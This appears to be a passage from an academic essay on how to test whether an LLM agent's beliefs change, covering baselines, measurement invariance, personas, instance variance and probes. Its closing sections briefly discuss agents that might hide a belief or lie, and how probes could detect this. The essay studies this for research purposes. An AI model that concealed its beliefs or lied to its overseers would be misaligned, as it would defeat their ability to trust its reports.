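Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out, using two baselines missing from Geng and colleagues' study. One has nothing between the two measurements, and the other has an equally long but irrelevant text. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares a model's bias scores in different languages, uses the term "noise floor" for how far a score moves when nothing has changed, and finds no earlier work in its area that reported one. If an agent's probability moves by 0.12 on average when it reads nothing and by 0.17 when it reads the log, noise could account for most of the 0.17.

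A question's meaning can change even when its wording doesn't. If the agent has walked into another room since the first measurement, "the door" may refer to a different door. Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma 3 a conversation about chakras in which the model plays a god. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%, but its accuracy on questions about its own identity, such as "Are you a large language model?", fell from 90% to 63%. "You" may have come to mean the god. To check whether a question's meaning has changed, researchers can use descriptions that specify what they are asking about, such as "the steel door in the north wall" or "the language model Gemma 3".

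Earlier questions are part of the context too. Contreras cites work in which models' self-descriptions shifted by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on. Researchers can prevent this by asking each question in its own copy of the conversation. They can also question some agents only after the log, to see whether the first measurement affected the second.

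The measuring instrument can change as well. Psychologists call the condition for comparing two sets of scores measurement invariance, which *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human psychological tests, defines formally for different groups of people. For a belief-change experiment, the condition becomes

F(X | z, before) = F(X | z, after)

where X is the score, z is the agent's credence, and F is the distribution of scores that an agent with that credence would produce. Suppose an agent's score on a scale from 0 to 100 is 10 + 80z before it reads the log. If the formula is 20 + 80z afterwards, every score rises by 10, and researchers can correct for this by subtracting the rise for an unrelated claim.

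If the formula is 10 + 40z afterwards, subtracting the control's change from the target's doesn't work. The score for a control claim with a credence of 0.2 falls from 26 to 18, while the score for a target claim with a credence of 0.8 falls from 74 to 42. The target's score falls by 24 points more than the control's, although neither belief has changed. Control claims should therefore start at about the same score as the target.

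Control claims should also concern the same subject as the claim being tested. Lampinen and colleagues' probes kept working on general science questions while their output reversed on the topic of the conversation, so a check that used only general knowledge would have missed the reversal. In the door experiment, a good control would be a claim about the door's colour or material. If researchers use a judge model or an encoder, they should use the same version to score the "before" and "after" texts together, in random order.

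A role is harder to rule out because it can change an agent's answers, its actions and a probe's output all at once. Starting a new conversation would end the role, but it would also remove the log. Researchers therefore need four groups of agents, which get both the log and the role, only the log, only the role, or neither. If the score rises whenever an agent has the role, with or without the log, the log didn't persuade the agent.

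Researchers can also tell the agent to stop playing any role and then ask again. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model seemed to criticise its earlier statements about chakras, the probe's output moved partway back. That exchange may have given the model reasons to doubt those statements as well as ending the role, so a neutral instruction would be a cleaner test. An agent that believes the door is open because of the log should still say it is open after such an instruction.

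None of these controls shows that the agent responded to the log's content. To test this, researchers can give other agents a version of the log that records the opposite. If the probability rises after both versions, reading a log raised it regardless of the content.

### Whose belief changed

A belief can change only in a particular believer. Chalmers considers the model, the hardware that runs it, the virtual instance and the thread as candidates for the believer. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to fit one coherent set of beliefs. He prefers the thread, a chain of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last. A thread can continue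 even if a company switches the conversation to another model partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to another model introduces a new mind. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for each token, which its attention mechanism uses later. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those words without the plan to end on "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another machine, it recomputes almost identical vectors from the text and so keeps the plan.

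Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates based on personas, which are stable characters that a model can take up in many conversations, such as the helpful assistant or the "evil" character that appears in emergent misalignment. On the instance-persona view, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. On the model-persona view, the mind is the machinery in the model that produces a persona wherever it appears, so everyone who talks to a model's assistant is talking to the same believer. If one user credibly tells it p and another credibly tells it not-p, it believes both. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

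In a small experiment, researchers took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious and edited the vectors stored for the model's own earlier words to make them more like those of the assistant persona. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials before the edit and a language model in all ten after it. The model seems to have kept up its persona partly by attending to its own past activations.

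In a second experiment, while Qwen was processing the user's words, its position on the scale from assistant to other characters hardly depended on which persona it used in its replies, and seemed to represent the user instead. Both results are preliminary, but researchers using probes to check whether a persona has changed should measure while the agent is writing.

How to describe a result depends on what counts as the believer. If the model is defined by its weights, persuasion within one conversation can change the beliefs of a virtual instance but not those of the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but researchers then question new instances, none of which held the old belief. If a conversation brings out a new persona, the instance-persona view implies that one believer has replaced another and that neither has changed its beliefs.

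The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing in a chatbot persists through a conversation in the way a person does. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a new doctor at every appointment, where even complete notes don't make the new doctor the same person as the last. The essay replies that a doctor brings much besides the notes, whereas a model's weights are fixed and the text is its only input. Researchers don't have to settle this to report their findings accurately. They can say that instances shown the log gave an average probability of 0.7 and instances not shown it gave 0.3.

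### How much depends on the instance

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's reported probability depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each of their domains, for example about how likely a player was to be a werewolf, without asking for a number. They sampled five passages of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five separate times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

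Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different passages about the same case. Smolin and Wilder summarised this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between passages, and W is the variance among answers that follow the same passage. The result was typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from which line of reasoning it had followed.

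Whether that half counts as noise depends on whether the beliefs being measured belong to the model or to its individual instances. A study of the model should average over many passages, because each is a random draw. In a study of instances, the same differences may be real differences of belief, which averaging would hide.

This also affects how researchers should estimate the noise floor. Suppose the reports about a case have a variance of 0.01, half from differences between passages and half from differences between answers after the same passage. The average of five answers after one passage has a variance of 0.005 + 0.005/5 = 0.006, while the average of five answers that each follow a different passage has a variance of 0.01/5 = 0.002. Repeating only the final question can therefore make an estimate of the model's belief look more precise than it is.

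In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages per case and collected all 16 outputs after each passage. Outputs after one passage still predicted outputs after another passage about the same case, which suggests that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better when both outputs followed the same passage, sometimes by a lot.

The text alone might explain some of that advantage. If a passage ends by calling a player quite suspicious, almost any reader could guess roughly what number comes next. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the passages to a different model. If it produced much the same probabilities, the similarity wouldn't depend on anything specific to the model that did the reasoning.

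### Whether there was a belief to change

An agent can only change a belief it has. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, published in March 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues used a version of Twenty Questions to test whether models keep a choice they haven't stated. One model had to choose a target from a numbered list of ten numbers or ten words, and a second model tried to guess it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model in the copy which item it had selected, so this question never appeared in the game itself. The table shows how often the answer changed from one turn to the next, for models without extended reasoning.

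| Model | Numbers (%) | Words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 22.6 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.5 | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 | 12.3 |

For each of these models, the target changed at least once in 95% or more of the games. Yet a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers to the other player.

Random sampling doesn't explain the changes, because these models always gave their most probable answer. But some of the changes may have been slight. In the word game, the probabilities that DeepSeek-v3.1 gave to the ten items moved only modestly between turns. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, averaged 0.09, about the same as for a shift from 50–50 to 70–30 between two options. A model that gives several items almost equal probability can switch between them without having abandoned any choice.

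The models may never have made a choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports similar drift when nothing in the context established a choice. When the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", both models tested recovered the choice in all 160 cases, and the drift fell to almost zero. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that models lose hidden choices.

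*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that helps explain the drift. Suppose a model is hosting a game of hangman and the board shows "_ake". The secret word could be "cake" or "lake", and the player asks whether it contains a C. The answer should be yes for "cake" and no for "lake". But a model that sees only the public conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, because the conversation is the same. It can't answer correctly in both cases unless the conversation reveals which word it chose. Reasoning models have the same problem if the chat software deletes their reasoning between turns, as it usually does.

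The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either secret. A model that always chose "cake" after a particular opening message could recompute that choice at every turn and stay consistent. In the drift experiments, models mostly failed to do this. When Baldelli and colleagues gave agents a private memory that persisted between turns, the agents could stick to one secret.

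The limit is less severe than it sounds for beliefs about the world. A model can draw on facts stored in its weights and on anything its context says about the door. It can also settle on an answer within a single response before writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the answer a model favoured became stable before it appeared in the text, even when that answer was wrong. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), models had to answer from two contradictory documents. A direction in Qwen's activations showed which document the model was following, with an AUROC of 0.99, but mainly while the model was forming its answer. Probes at the end of the prompt worked much less well.

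A state like this may not exist until someone asks the question. Before giving an agent the log, researchers should copy the conversation many times and ask the agent about the door in each copy. If it says the door is open in half the copies and locked in the other half, it has no settled view for the log to overturn. It could still have a credence of about 0.5, which researchers can check by offering it bets at different odds across the copies. If its choices don't fit any single credence, the log may have given the agent a belief it didn't have before.

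### Four patterns and what each account makes of them

Suppose the controls have ruled out chance, a changed question and a changed instrument as explanations for a changed score, and researchers have recorded the agent's words, its actions and a probe's output. The table shows what four possible results would mean under each account of belief.

| What changed | Internal representation | Dispositions | Best interpretation | Choices |
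|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only words | Probably no change | Partial change | No change, if another motive explains the words | No change |
| Words and actions | Changed, unless there is good evidence that the probe reads the belief | Changed, if the pattern is broad | Changed, unless new goals explain it better | Changed, if preferences stayed the same |
| Only the probe | Changed only if the new state can guide behaviour | No change found | No change | No change |
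| All three | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed, if preferences stayed the same |

Most of the accounts imply that an agent's belief hasn't changed if only its words have. An agent that now says the door is open but still fetches the key has probably adopted a way of talking, perhaps to please whoever it was speaking to. A dispositionalist would say the agent has partly acquired the belief, because assertion is one of the things believers do. On this view, the agent is closer to believing the door is open if it also draws conclusions from that claim in conversation than if it just repeats it.

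When the agent's words and actions change but the probe's output doesn't, most of the disagreement is about the probe. Representationalists have to decide whether the probe missed the new belief or the agent merely accepts, for practical purposes, that the door is open. They can check whether editing the activations along the probe's direction changed the agent's moves before the experiment. If it always did, the unchanged output is a serious reason to doubt that the agent's belief changed. If it never did, the probe has little bearing on the question.

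A change in the probe's output alone is weak evidence of a changed belief on any account of belief. *Are language models rational?* notes that carrying information isn't enough for belief, which needs an internal state of believing. But a representationalist could suspect that the agent now believes the door is open and has a reason to hide this belief, or was told to fetch the key regardless. Researchers could remove that instruction, or penalise the agent for fetching the key when the door is open. If the agent then walks straight to the door, the probe had detected something the first tests missed, and a dispositionalist would also agree that a relevant disposition had changed.

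On all the accounts, a belief has changed when all the measures change together. Goldstein and Levinstein, who look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, would find this pattern the most convincing. But a model playing a role could produce the same pattern. On Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day", Gemma 3's accuracy on general science questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the output of their first probe reversed too. These results don't show that the model had stopped believing the science, because the instruction explains both and the model had no new evidence. An agent's actions could easily have changed as well if the instruction had covered them.

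### Whether prediction is enough

Many researchers would say they don't need to choose between these accounts. Saying that an agent believes the door is open is useful if it lets them predict what the agent will do, whatever belief turns out to be. Smolin and Wilder defend their work on these purely predictive grounds. Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, which leaves open whether it has real beliefs. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also suggests that it may be useful to treat a chatbot's character as if it had beliefs that continue through a conversation.

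DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that this standard is too generous, because attributing mental states to whatever we can interpret as having them gives AI systems too many. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Shanahan takes a middle position in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He says we naturally use "belief" to make sense of creatures whose behaviour changes in response to what they find out about the world, so we can use the word with less caution as language models become able to see, retrieve web pages and run code.

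The predictive reply is good enough for most belief-change experiments. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent will try the door needs a reliable forecast, and a theory of belief would add little to it. Researchers still need the controls, because the rival explanations lead to different forecasts. If the agent is playing a role, it should go back to fetching the key when the role ends. If the higher score was due to chance, it should tend to fall when researchers repeat the measurement. If the agent has only started using the scale differently, its moves shouldn't change.

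A researcher who justifies attributing a belief to an agent by the attribution's usefulness therefore has to use it to predict something other than the score that changed, preferably in a situation new to the agent. Asking the same question before and after a conversation doesn't test such a prediction, however much the score changes.

Prediction is a less satisfactory standard when researchers want to know whether an agent is lying, because that depends on what it believed when it spoke. If an agent says the door is locked after the probe's output has switched to "open", the agent might be lying or the probe might be wrong. If the agent's behaviour in every test so far fits both explanations, researchers can't use it to choose between them, and the action that would reveal a lie may be the one they are trying to prevent. They then have to rely on how accurate the probe was in earlier cases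 where the agent's later actions showed what it had believed.
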